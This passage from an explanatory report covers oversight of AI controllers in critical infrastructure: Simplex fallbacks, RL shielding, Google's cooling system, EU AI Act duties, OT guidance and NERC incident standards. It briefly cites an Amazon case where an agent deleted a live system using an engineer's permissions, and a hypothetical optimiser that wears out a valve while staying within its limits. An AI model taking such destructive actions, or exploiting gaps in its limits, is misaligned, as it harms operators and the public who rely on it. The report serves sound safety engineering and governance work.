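Below 8.4 metres, the AI system can fill the tank at an hour when no operator would, and nobody needs to know its reasons to be confident that the tank won't overflow. The calculation would be the same if the supplier replaced the AI system. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a main advantage, because engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof each time the complicated controller changes.

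The owner also has to decide when the AI system gets control back. If this happens as soon as the level drops below 8.4 metres, the valve may open and close repeatedly. Waiting until the level falls to 8 metres, or until an operator has looked at the problem, would avoid this.

### Shielding a learned controller

Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a "shield" before training from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The method treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. It finds every state from which the controller can always avoid breaking the rule, and the shield permits only actions that lead to those states.

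In their example, a 100-litre hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To reduce wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield refuses to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. The rule did not include the 93-litre limit, which the software derived by looking ahead.

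A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or it can check the action the learner chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. An owner can add the second kind to a system that is already trained. That shield then has to stay in place permanently, because a learner may keep proposing unsafe actions if the shield always replaces them.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation under the model. The shield therefore allows a strange but safe action. But the guarantee no longer holds if the real tank does something the model rules out.

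Building the model is the hard part for infrastructure. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model automatically and computes the shield in a few lines of code, and demonstrates it on small grid worlds where an agent must avoid lava or a pursuer. A program can read the rules of such a world from its code, but somebody has to take measurements at a waterworks to build a model of it.

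### Cooling Google's data centres

The best-known industrial example began in 2016, when DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Staff decided whether to follow each recommendation. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the system saved around 40 per cent of the energy used for cooling. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers later criticised this figure because it had not been peer reviewed and nobody could reproduce it.

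The operators learned from the recommendations, for example that it could be better to spread the cooling load over more machines. But they also found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether the system could do it directly. It began to do so in 2017, and the companies announced the change in August 2018. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

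1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence, as well as any that break the safety constraints defined by the operators.
4. It sends the best remaining actions to the data centre.
5. The local control system checks them against its own constraints and carries them out.

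If the AI system breaks a constraint anyway, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and the equipment changes over smoothly. Operators can also switch from AI control to the conventional on-site rules at any time. The arrangement resembles Simplex, although Gamble and Gao don't claim to have proved that the fallback could recover from every state the AI system might reach.

By the companies' own figures, cooling efficiency rose over nine months from 12 per cent above its historical level to around 30 per cent above it. Gamble and Gao say that they kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and that they planned to widen the range later.

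The system still surprised its operators. One of them, Dan Fuenffinger, called it "amazing" that the system had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The operators did not need to predict this or approve it each time, because it broke none of their constraints. It is easy to understand afterwards, since chilling water takes less energy in cold weather. But a company announcement is likely to mention the surprises that worked, so we can't tell from it how many others the constraints had to stop.

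### Cooling trials since 2018

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives much more detail. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, tested a similar algorithm at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI system and Trane's conventional controller took turns running the cooling plant on alternate days. The AI system used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

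Every five minutes, the software considered 100,000 combinations of settings. For each one, several neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. The software kept a combination only if

μ + ασ ≤ *u*

where μ is the average prediction for a quantity, σ is how much the networks disagree, α sets the degree of caution and *u* is the limit.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 7°C and α is 2. For a familiar setting, the networks predict 6.4°C with a spread of 0.2. Adding twice the spread gives 6.8°C, so the setting passes. For an unfamiliar one, they predict 6.2°C with a spread of 0.5, which gives 7.2°C, so the software discards it even though its average prediction is lower. The filter tends to remove actions that are poorly covered by the training data, but it can pass well-covered actions that still surprise the operators. It can also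 fail when all the networks make the same mistake, as the forecasters in Bahi and Masrur's experiment did.

Software can always obey a limit on its own settings, such as a minimum pump speed, but it can only predict whether a future temperature will stay within a limit. Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within limits, so the buildings' own control system ran separate safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

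Evidence from working sites has grown slowly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the Trane work consists of two field experiments, not a broad rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a learned controller in a production data centre, but still lists safety and the difficulty of interpreting such controllers as problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that first imitated existing practice and then had its unsafe actions corrected. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than controllers that only lost reward for doing so, and still saved substantial power. This supports enforcing limits separately, because a learned controller can trade a penalty inside the reward against other gains.

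### Harm inside the limits

A series of actions can do damage even if the limits allow each one. Suppose the inlet valve on the town's tank wears out after 100,000 movements. Operators move it ten times a day, so it should last about 27 years. The AI system finds that it can save a little money by moving the valve every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Every movement keeps the water level within its limits, but the valve wears out in less than a year. The fallback controller relies on the same valve, so it could not take over properly once the valve had worn out.

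The look-ahead in Simplex doesn't catch this because it tracks the water level, not the valve's condition. The owner could add a limit, such as 20 movements a day. Alshiekh and colleagues' three-second rule has the same purpose. But someone has to think of valve wear before writing a rule about it, whereas an operator who asks why the valve keeps moving might discover the problem without having foreseen it.

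Limits also fail when two systems share equipment. In the earlier example, two neighbouring grid companies each made a change that looked safe in its own simulation, but together the changes overloaded a shared line. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) offers a remedy in which each component must stay within stated bounds, on the assumption that the others stay within theirs. The shared line had 100 megawatts to spare, so each company could promise to call the other before adding more than 50. The busbar split would add 80, so it would require a call even though it looks safe from the first control room.

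Limits on what a system may do can rule out better results. In the RAND simulations, confining the AI players to small changes prevented the collapses but kept welfare below its best level.

Limits are also harder to rely on when the plant is already outside them. Simplex can guarantee safety only if the plant starts in a state from which the fallback can recover. At the substation, the line is already overloaded, and neither remedy is certain to keep it within its rating if something else fails. A strict rule would make the system ask the operator's permission for either remedy when she is busiest, and it wouldn't help her choose between them. Freedom to act within limits is therefore least useful in an emergency, unless owners have prepared separate emergency limits, such as a higher load that a line can carry for 15 minutes.

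### Systemic surprise

In their paper on bounded autonomy, Sharma and Pursiainen raise a more general objection. They argue that crises in critical infrastructure often come from risks that people don't fully understand, don't recognise as risks or can't imagine. They regard such surprises as a permanent feature of connected infrastructure, so they don't expect better AI to eliminate them.

They conclude that AI systems should act only within bounds, under people who keep authority over the most serious decisions. They describe four arrangements, which can operate side by side:

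| Arrangement | Role of people | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | Balancing a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action first | Restoring service or reconfiguring a network |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and the points at which people must step in | Crises and disaster recovery |

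Even the fully automated arrangement has predefined safety constraints and a fallback. The busbar split, though, would still require a person's approval.

The premise about surprise applies to people too. If nobody can imagine a risk, the engineers who set the limits can't either. Sharma and Pursiainen also don't test whether relying on people in command, working under stress, would work better in a crisis than relying on limits written in calm conditions.

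Engineers can set a limit without anticipating what will cause a problem, which is an advantage over a learned controller. The tank's monitor closes the valve at 8.4 metres whether the extra water comes from a storm, a software fault or sabotage. But the engineers do have to anticipate how fast the problem can develop. If a second pump they didn't know about raises the level by 0.3 metres a minute, the monitor could read 8.39 metres and not start closing the valve until a minute later, at 8.69. The level could then reach 9.29 metres.

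Monitors also depend on evidence gathered beforehand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a Simplex design because no amount of testing and proof can guarantee that a system will meet only the conditions its designers anticipated. But the monitor's thresholds in that design come from testing and its safety constraints from proof, so an error in either can also affect the monitor.

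### The price of tight limits

An owner who worries about unknown pumps can assume that the water rises faster. Suppose the tank must also hold at least 3 metres of water for firefighting. With a check every minute and a valve that takes 2 minutes to close, the AI system can work within the following range of water levels.

| Fastest rise assumed | Takeover level | Usable depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m a minute | 8.4 m | 5.4 m |
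| 0.3 m a minute | 8.1 m | 5.1 m |
| 0.5 m a minute | 7.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 1 m a minute | 6 m | 3 m |

The most cautious assumption removes 44 per cent of the depth that the AI system could use to store water pumped with cheap electricity. If the limits allow only what operators already do, the system can't surprise anyone, but there is little reason to buy it.

Tight limits can reduce safety if people switch the protection off. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable it. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the results that the system should wait until there were less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert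 pilot would already have acted. Pilots can also select smaller safety margins for low flying.

Better engineering can restore some of the system's lost freedom to operate without adding risk. Checking the tank every ten seconds instead of every minute would raise the most cautious takeover level from 6 metres to about 6.8. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the fallback is safe, so the fallback can be a more capable controller, even another neural network.

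### Who has to justify the limits?

An AI system that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If the system has limits on what it may do, people have to justify those limits rather than each decision in advance. To justify a limit on the level in a tank, for example, an engineer would need evidence that the walls are safe at 9 metres, that no combination of pumps can raise the level faster than 0.2 metres a minute, and that the valve closes within 2 minutes even when it is old.

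The safeguards need evidence of their own. Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify:

- **Protection.** A fault in the untrusted controller can't corrupt the fallback or the software that switches between them. *S3A* (2012) moves both to a separate chip, so that malicious software in the main controller can't reach them.
- **Timeliness.** The fallback always runs when it has to. A perfect controller that starts a minute late would let the tank overflow.
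- **Fault tolerance.** The fallback still works when the faults that engineers have planned for occur. If the monitor shares a level sensor with the AI system and the sensor sticks at 8 metres, neither will react.

Much of this evidence concerns pumps, valves and sensors, which engineers understand better than neural networks. A regulator could check the tank calculation in an afternoon. Some limits also depend on value judgements. Engineers can calculate when the tank will overflow, but the 3-metre reserve depends on how much fire risk the town will accept for cheaper water. The town's representatives should therefore have a say in that figure, and the supplier of the AI system should not set it alone.

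Limits also do not show that the system inside them is sound. A flawed controller may push the tank towards 8.4 metres every night until the fallback takes over, so frequent takeovers are a reason to investigate. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a concept note from the American standards agency NIST (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), likewise lists explainability and fail-safe operation as separate needs.

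Owners also have to repeat the justification for every change to the limits, and they will be tempted to widen the limits after a good year. Suppose the tank's owner wants to raise the takeover level from 8.4 to 8.6 metres because the AI system has run for 12 months without an overflow. If the level never came near 8.4 metres in that time, the record is almost no evidence that the change is safe. A new valve that closes in one minute would be a good reason, because 9 − 0.2 × (1 + 1) is 8.6.

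## What do laws and official guidance require today?

A careful owner might choose to adopt the checks, explanations and limits described so far. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that puts heavier duties on riskier systems, will make some of them compulsory. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI, but not when the AI system is part of critical infrastructure.

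### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems, but it excludes systems listed under critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2). The right covers the other high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It applies when a decision has legal effects on a person, or affects them about as much, and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

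According to *AI Act Update*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Commission counts electricity among the essential services for which AI credit checks are high-risk. If an electricity company turned a household away because an AI system rated its credit poorly, the household could ask for an explanation. But because of the exception, Article 86 would give the same household no right to ask why an AI system on the grid cut off its power during a shortage.

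There is a reasonable case for the exception. Most switching actions don't single anyone out, and a right to an explanation could lead to thousands of identical requests after every power cut. The case is weaker when software chooses which district loses power.

Article 86 would not have helped the substation operator in any case, because it entitles the person affected to an explanation after the decision, and she needed evidence before 19:18.

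### Duties on suppliers and owners

Other parts of the Act do apply to high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. They divide the duties between the "provider", which develops the system or has it developed, and the "deployer", which uses it. At the substation, the provider is the software supplier and the deployer is the grid company that owns the equipment.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
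|---|---|---|
| 12 | Supplier | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 13 | Supplier | Make the system transparent enough for the owner to interpret its output |
| 14 | Supplier | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use |
| 26 | Owner | Follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the system |
| 73 | Supplier | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

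Article 13 comes closest of these to a duty to explain. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for its owner to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". According to Recital 72, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suppliers should provide this transparency before they sell the system or put it into service, and should design the system so that owners can understand how it works.

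A supplier might meet that duty with a good manual. It could state that the assistant's predicted flows are usually within 25 megawatts of the measured ones, and that its training data included no evenings with two lines out of service. This would help the operator interpret a recommendation, but she still wouldn't know why the assistant chose the split at 19:02. A stricter authority might expect the software to show which readings drove each recommendation. The Act requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", which is consistent with either approach.

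Technical standards could settle the question, because the Act presumes that a system built to an official European standard meets the matching legal requirement. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. In October 2026 they published one standard, on how suppliers manage quality, and they are still working on the rest.

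### What human oversight involves

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The adopted law is more specific than the Commission's 2021 proposal, as the guide *EU AI Act human oversight* points out, and lists five things that the people in charge must be able to do:

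- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The Act comes closest to addressing unexpected decisions where it refers to unexpected performance. The operator must be able to notice such performance and deal with it, but the system doesn't have to wait for her or give her a reason. On the ten-level scale of automation, a level 5 system could comply by asking her to approve the split without offering any evidence. A level 7 system, which acts first and reports afterwards, might also comply if she could reverse the split in time to prevent harm.

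The stop button needs more careful design on a grid than on a single machine, because some of the switching plans that Westerbeck and colleagues studied cause harm if they stop halfway. The button would have to undo the completed steps or finish the rest.

Article 26 requires owners to use the system according to its instructions and to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A trainee alone on the night shift probably lacks the competence. An experienced operator who needs a manager's permission to refuse a recommendation may lack the authority, particularly when the manager is unavailable.

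Together these duties give the operator the means to question a decision. They don't require anyone to justify it in advance.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the national authorities that supervise the market. The developer's guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* gives a limit of 15 days, and less in severe cases. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the limit was two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Investigators rarely know the cause of a blackout within two days, so the first report would mostly cover what happened and which system was involved.

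activeMind.legal's version of *Article 73* narrows the duty for suppliers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. They need to notify only incidents involving breaches of fundamental rights. A grid company that builds its own assistant might be in this position, and would then report a blackout under the other law.

This duty applies only to serious incidents. If the assistant recommends a split because of a broken meter and the operator refuses, nobody has to report it, though the supplier's other customers would benefit from hearing about it.

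### When the duties begin

The rules for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law dated 8 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards weren't ready (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Article 73 of the AI Act kept its original start date of August 2026, but it can have little effect on infrastructure until those rules apply.

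Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The briefing says public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. But Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) calls the position of public authorities unclear, which matters for city-run waterworks.

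A private grid company could therefore install an assistant in November 2027 and run it for years without these duties. The law could apply, however, if retraining the assistant counts as a significant change in design. This is harder to judge for learned systems than for ordinary machinery. If the supplier retrains the assistant every winter on new data, its recommendations may change a great deal while its documented design stays the same.

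### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk?

Much of the AI in critical infrastructure may never have to meet these duties, because the Act's entry for critical infrastructure covers only "safety components". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret the phrase narrowly. A system is high-risk under this entry only if it meets three conditions:

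1. Its intended use is as a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical damage that could hurt people or property.
2. That use is in the management and operation of digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
3. Its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that an EU country has identified as critical under a separate directive on resilience.

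The Commission lists six functions that meet the first condition: detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for maintenance without which the infrastructure could become dangerous, preventing harm, controlling or limiting it, mitigating its consequences, and supervising another system that does one of these jobs. Tools that only inform people, organise work or improve efficiency don't qualify, nor do tools used solely for cyber security.

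The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from both sides of the line.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicts the load on a network |
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Water | Senses pressure in a water monitoring system | – |
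| Gas | – | Predicts pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | – | Patrols a plant as a robot that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasts demand; warns the control room of likely outages |

The road traffic examples are fairly easy to follow, since a system that changes traffic lights can cause a crash, unlike one that draws charts. The electricity examples are harder. The Commission counts a tool as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data and supports decisions about critical functions. It excludes a tool that detects anomalies for an operator to check, because this only enriches the operator's decision, but a supplier could honestly describe the same product either way.

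The Commission says it leaves out the tool that warns of outages because the tool is one precaution among several, the operator decides what to do, and a false warning does not itself create an outage. But an operator may switch loads in response to a false warning and overload another line. If the tool has been reliable for years, the operator may also stop looking for trouble and miss an outage that the tool fails to predict. A tool that only advises can still affect how many wrong actions go ahead, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

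In another example, the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast of imbalance between supply and demand could mislead the market, affect grid stability and cause problems with the electricity supply. It still excludes the forecasting system because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm.

### An optimiser that acts unexpectedly

Suppose a designated critical entity owns the AI system that fills the town's water tank when electricity is cheap. The system's purpose is to save money, and a separate monitor closes the valve at 8.4 metres whatever the system does. The Commission wants authorities to take such backups into account, so the AI system would probably not be high-risk. For the same reasons, a system that saves energy in data-centre cooling, as Google's does, would probably not be high-risk. The monitor itself is unlikely to count as AI under the Act if it follows a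 fixed rule that an engineer wrote.

This result is sensible for overflow, because the monitor prevents it. But the AI system might also move the valve 288 times a day and wear it out within a year, as in the earlier example. The Act would not require the supplier to build in a log of those movements, or the owner to assign a trained person to watch them. An owner who follows good engineering practice by adding an independent safeguard may therefore no longer be legally required to keep the records that would show the safeguard wearing out.

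An optimiser's surprising behaviour would not by itself change its legal position. Classification depends on the intended use, which the supplier sets out before the system is in operation.

The substation assistant is a closer case. It responds to an overload that could damage a line, and the Commission's examples include a tool that supports decisions on power load. But the assistant only recommends actions, and ordinary protection will disconnect the line at 19:20 whatever the operator does. While it only recommends, an authority could defend either answer, though the backup protection and the out-of-scope examples seem to favour treating it as out of scope. That position would be much harder to defend if the assistant opened breakers itself to prevent damage.

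In a borderline case, the supplier's advertising could decide whether a system is classified as high-risk. Simon and colleagues report that authorities may infer the intended use from promotional material and technical documents, and that a contract clause against high-risk use isn't enough to avoid the classification. Similar software could therefore be classified differently if one supplier advertises fewer burnt-out transformers, which is a safety function, and another advertises lower costs, which is optimisation.

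The draft guidelines also define "safety component" more narrowly for infrastructure than for products. For infrastructure, the Commission asks mainly whether the system has a protective function. For lifts, as Simon and colleagues explain, a safety component includes a part whose failure would endanger people, even if safety isn't its purpose. Software that controls how fast the doors close is one, because a fault could injure someone. The same test applied to infrastructure would cover software that controls a water valve if its failure could flood a street.

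However, it doesn't apply that test consistently. For example, it treats a traffic control system that gives some road users priority as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could block ambulances or cause accidents. That reasoning is based on the consequences of failure, like the reasoning about lift doors. A waterworks owner therefore can't be sure which approach an authority would take.

### Who has to know?

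Under the condition about critical entities, two waterworks could run identical software and only one would have to meet the high-risk duties. Size and importance to the country are reasonable grounds for heavier duties, but an overflowing tank does the same damage to nearby houses whoever owns it.

The owner doesn't have to disclose its status as a critical entity to the supplier, since that information may be sensitive, so the supplier may not know whether its product is high-risk. The European Commission suggests that suppliers can build to the high-risk standard anyway, and that owners can require this in their purchasing documents without giving the reason. If enough owners do so, suppliers will also apply the standard to products that the law doesn't classify as high-risk.

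The guidelines are not strictly binding, but authorities will probably start from them. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, says that a company that departs from them needs a file setting out the reasons for its decision. It also reports that the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. In September 2026 the Commission's help page still listed the guidelines as a draft, so the examples above may change.

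### Aviation and rail

The Act's entry for critical infrastructure doesn't mention aircraft or trains. Mondaq explains that the Act has only limited direct effect on civil aviation and rail products and relies on each sector's own legislation to introduce AI requirements. The Digital Omnibus also amends the EU's main civil aviation regulation.

Leaving the details to each sector lets a specialist regulator write a rule for one kind of unexpected decision, made at one speed. Under ICAO's collision-avoidance procedures, adopted after the Überlingen collision, pilots must follow an advisory immediately even if a controller disagrees. A general law on human oversight could hardly include that instruction, because it would be dangerous in most other settings. The disadvantage is that AI assistants for train dispatchers and grid operators may face different explanation requirements, even when their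 software and risks are similar.

### The American and allied principles

The guidance on operational technology (OT) that CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025 covers many systems that the EU draft leaves out. It applies to machine-learning systems, language models and agents in OT whether or not they have a safety function, so it includes the optimiser at the water tank. But the agencies state that the guidance is voluntary, imposes no requirements and does not override existing law.

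Laws and official guidance treat systems that advise differently from systems that act. An owner can put an advisory system's recommendations through its existing procedure for approving changes to the plant. That works for a new maintenance schedule, where a review may take a week. It would be too slow for the busbar split, unless the owner had already reviewed that type of split and the operator only had to confirm that it suited the evening's conditions.

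For systems that act directly on equipment, the agencies warn that a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. They advise owners to limit such control unless a person is involved in the decisions. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they recommend points at which a person must step in. Three things could trigger such a point:

- a safety threshold, such as a water level of 8 metres
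- a reading from an alternative sensor that contradicts the one the AI system uses
- a change in the state of the plant, such as the loss of a line

These triggers are easy to program because none depends on whether the operator finds the action surprising. They would still catch some unexpected decisions, because systems are more likely to behave oddly when sensors disagree or equipment has just failed. They would miss an unexpected decision made during normal operation, when all the sensors agree.

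The agencies also want owners to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, for instance when the AI system's performance falls too low. They give no numbers, so each owner has to choose them. Suppose a grid company uses the 25-megawatt margin calculated earlier, and about one in ten of the assistant's predictions should fall outside it. The company decides to stop using the assistant if four or more of its last ten predictions miss the margin. If misses are independent, an assistant that is working as expected would fail this test in about 1.3 per cent of sets of ten predictions. If the grid had changed so much that half the predictions missed, the assistant would fail about 83 per cent of the time.

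Such a threshold works well for a cooling system that acts every five minutes. A control room that splits busbars twice a year would need five years to collect ten predictions, so it would have to rely on simulated cases or the quicker tests described earlier.

Returning to manual control also assumes that staff can still run the system by hand. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose manual skills, and recommend training them to check its output against other sensors or their own senses. For example, a technician might touch a pump to check the AI system's report that it is vibrating badly. The agencies also ask owners to plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. Operators should practise this before they have to do it during a storm.

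They advise owners to keep timestamped logs of the AI system's inputs and outputs, and to give the system its own identity in the logs, separate from any person's. A separate identity would have been useful in the Amazon case, where an agent acted with an engineer's permissions. If the log shows only the engineer's name, a later reader can't tell whether the engineer or the agent deleted the system.

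The document's firmest advice is that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology (OT). This goes further than anything in the AI Act, which would allow a language model to make such decisions if its supplier and owner met the duties for high-risk systems.

The agencies also admit that AI standards mostly concern office computing rather than OT. An owner who wants to follow their advice on explanation has no established way to test whether an explanation is good enough.

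### NIST's planned profile

The American standards agency NIST may eventually fill some of that gap. The concept note by Sheh and Stanley, dated 7 April 2026, starts work on a critical infrastructure version, or profile, of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The profile would suggest practices to infrastructure operators and help them tell developers what they need from an AI system.

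Several of the note's examples are relevant to unexpected decisions. One is a diagnostic assistant that gives "traceable, auditable rationales for recommendations". Another is a monitoring system whose owner checks whether conditions have moved outside the range in which engineers verified it, much like the substation's test for unfamiliar inputs. The note also describes optimisation systems that reduce their performance gradually and openly when conditions worsen, and alert the people supervising them. The EU draft would leave many such systems outside the high-risk rules.

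The note contains no requirements yet. NIST has invited owners, suppliers and researchers to contribute through seminars, working sessions and comments on drafts. Among other things, it is asking about gaps in practical guidance and policies that are hard to apply to AI. The finished profile could explain how detailed a rationale must be and how quickly it must be provided, which neither the AI Act nor the OT principles specify.

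### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. An opinion article in the Norwegian technology publication Digi.no describes it as an alternative to continuous human monitoring. A person approves the agent's work only at checkpoints, where a step is critical or irreversible. Between checkpoints, technical limits confine the agent to a defined mandate and zone, and other "watchdog" agents monitor its behaviour and raise an alarm if it deviates. A watchdog trained on the same data as the agent may make the same mistakes. The framework is guidance, not law, and it isn't specific to infrastructure.

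This instrument comes closest to requiring justification in advance, because it picks out particular actions for approval. It would have flagged the deletion at Amazon for approval if the agent, or the software around it, had recognised that deleting a live system was irreversible. But an agent that mistakes a live system for a test system may also classify the deletion as harmless. The checkpoint works better if the owner lists the commands that need approval and separate software enforces the list.

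The busbar split is harder to classify. An operator can undo it by closing a breaker, so it isn't irreversible, but a bad split could black out a hospital before anyone does. An owner would have to decide whether "critical" refers to the equipment, the possible harm or the time left to correct a mistake. A checkpoint would hold up emergency load shedding when delay does the most damage, so the approval would have to come in advance as part of the agent's mandate.

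### Trigger, timing and recipient

The instruments differ in what sets off the duty or advice, when somebody has to act on it and who receives the information.

| Instrument | Status | Trigger | Timing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Binding, but excludes critical infrastructure | A decision seriously affects a person | Afterwards, on request | The person affected |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 13 | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Supply of a high-risk system | Transparency before use, logs during use | The owner |
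| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Use of a high-risk system | During operation | The people overseeing the system |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Binding | A serious incident | Within days afterwards | National authorities |
| Commission's guidelines | Proposed, and not strictly binding when final | A question about whether a system is high-risk | Before sale or use | Suppliers, owners and authorities |
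| OT principles | Voluntary | Use of AI in OT, or a crossed threshold | Before and during operation | Owners, operators and auditors |
| NIST profile | Proposed, for voluntary use | Use of AI in critical infrastructure | Throughout the system's life | Owners and developers |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | A critical or irreversible step | Before the step | The person who approves it |

No requirement in the table takes effect just because an action is unexpected. A system's familiar and unfamiliar actions have the same legal status unless an unfamiliar one causes a serious incident or crosses a threshold the owner has set.

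An owner who wants more can require it in the contract with the supplier. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend contracts that oblige suppliers to describe their AI features in detail. They also want suppliers to tell customers about any sign that a system can give improper advice or act inappropriately, and owners to control when its AI features are switched off. A grid company could also require the assistant to provide predicted flows with any switching pattern new to a substation, along with the readings the pattern depends on. The supplier would then be contractually bound to provide that evidence, even if the assistant was never classed as high-risk.

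## How are unexpected decisions recorded, investigated and audited afterwards?

North American grid companies already have to explain some of what their automatic equipment does, whether or not it uses AI. Two mandatory reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) show how an owner can investigate an unexpected action.

### When protection equipment opens a breaker

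Protection equipment disconnects a line, transformer or generator when it detects a fault. NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* (PRC-004) applies whenever this equipment opens a breaker on the main grid, or when staff have to open one because the equipment failed to. The owner then has 120 days to decide whether the equipment misoperated, meaning that it failed to act, acted too slowly or acted unnecessarily.

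Nobody has to be surprised for this review to start. An opened breaker is enough, so owners examine correct operations along with faulty ones.

Under the standard, equipment operated "too slowly" if the delay caused protection elsewhere on the grid to operate. There is no limit in seconds. This test is practical, but it can miss equipment failures. In one of NERC's examples, two fast protection schemes on a line both fail, but this doesn't count as a misoperation because a slower scheme clears the fault before anything else disconnects. A similar rule for AI systems would overlook flawed reasoning whenever the outcome happened to be good.

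Once the owner finds the cause of a misoperation, it has 60 days to plan a correction and consider whether its other equipment needs the same one, or to declare that a correction is beyond its control or wouldn't improve reliability. The current version of the standard sets no deadline for finding the cause. This matters little for relays, which rarely fail internally, according to a 2011 letter from NERC's president that the standard quotes. Most relay errors come from things an engineer can find, such as wrong settings or poor maintenance. With a neural network, the owner might never find a cause, in which case the 60 days would never begin.

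### Sudden changes at solar, wind and battery plants

Solar farms, batteries and most new wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, which are software-controlled electronic converters. NERC's *Unexpected Inverter-Based Resource Event Mitigation*, or PRC-030, requires the owners of these plants to investigate when a plant loses all its output, or when its output changes within four seconds by at least 20 megawatts and at least 10 per cent of its capacity. The threshold for such a change is therefore 20 megawatts for a 150-megawatt plant and 40 megawatts for a 400-megawatt plant.

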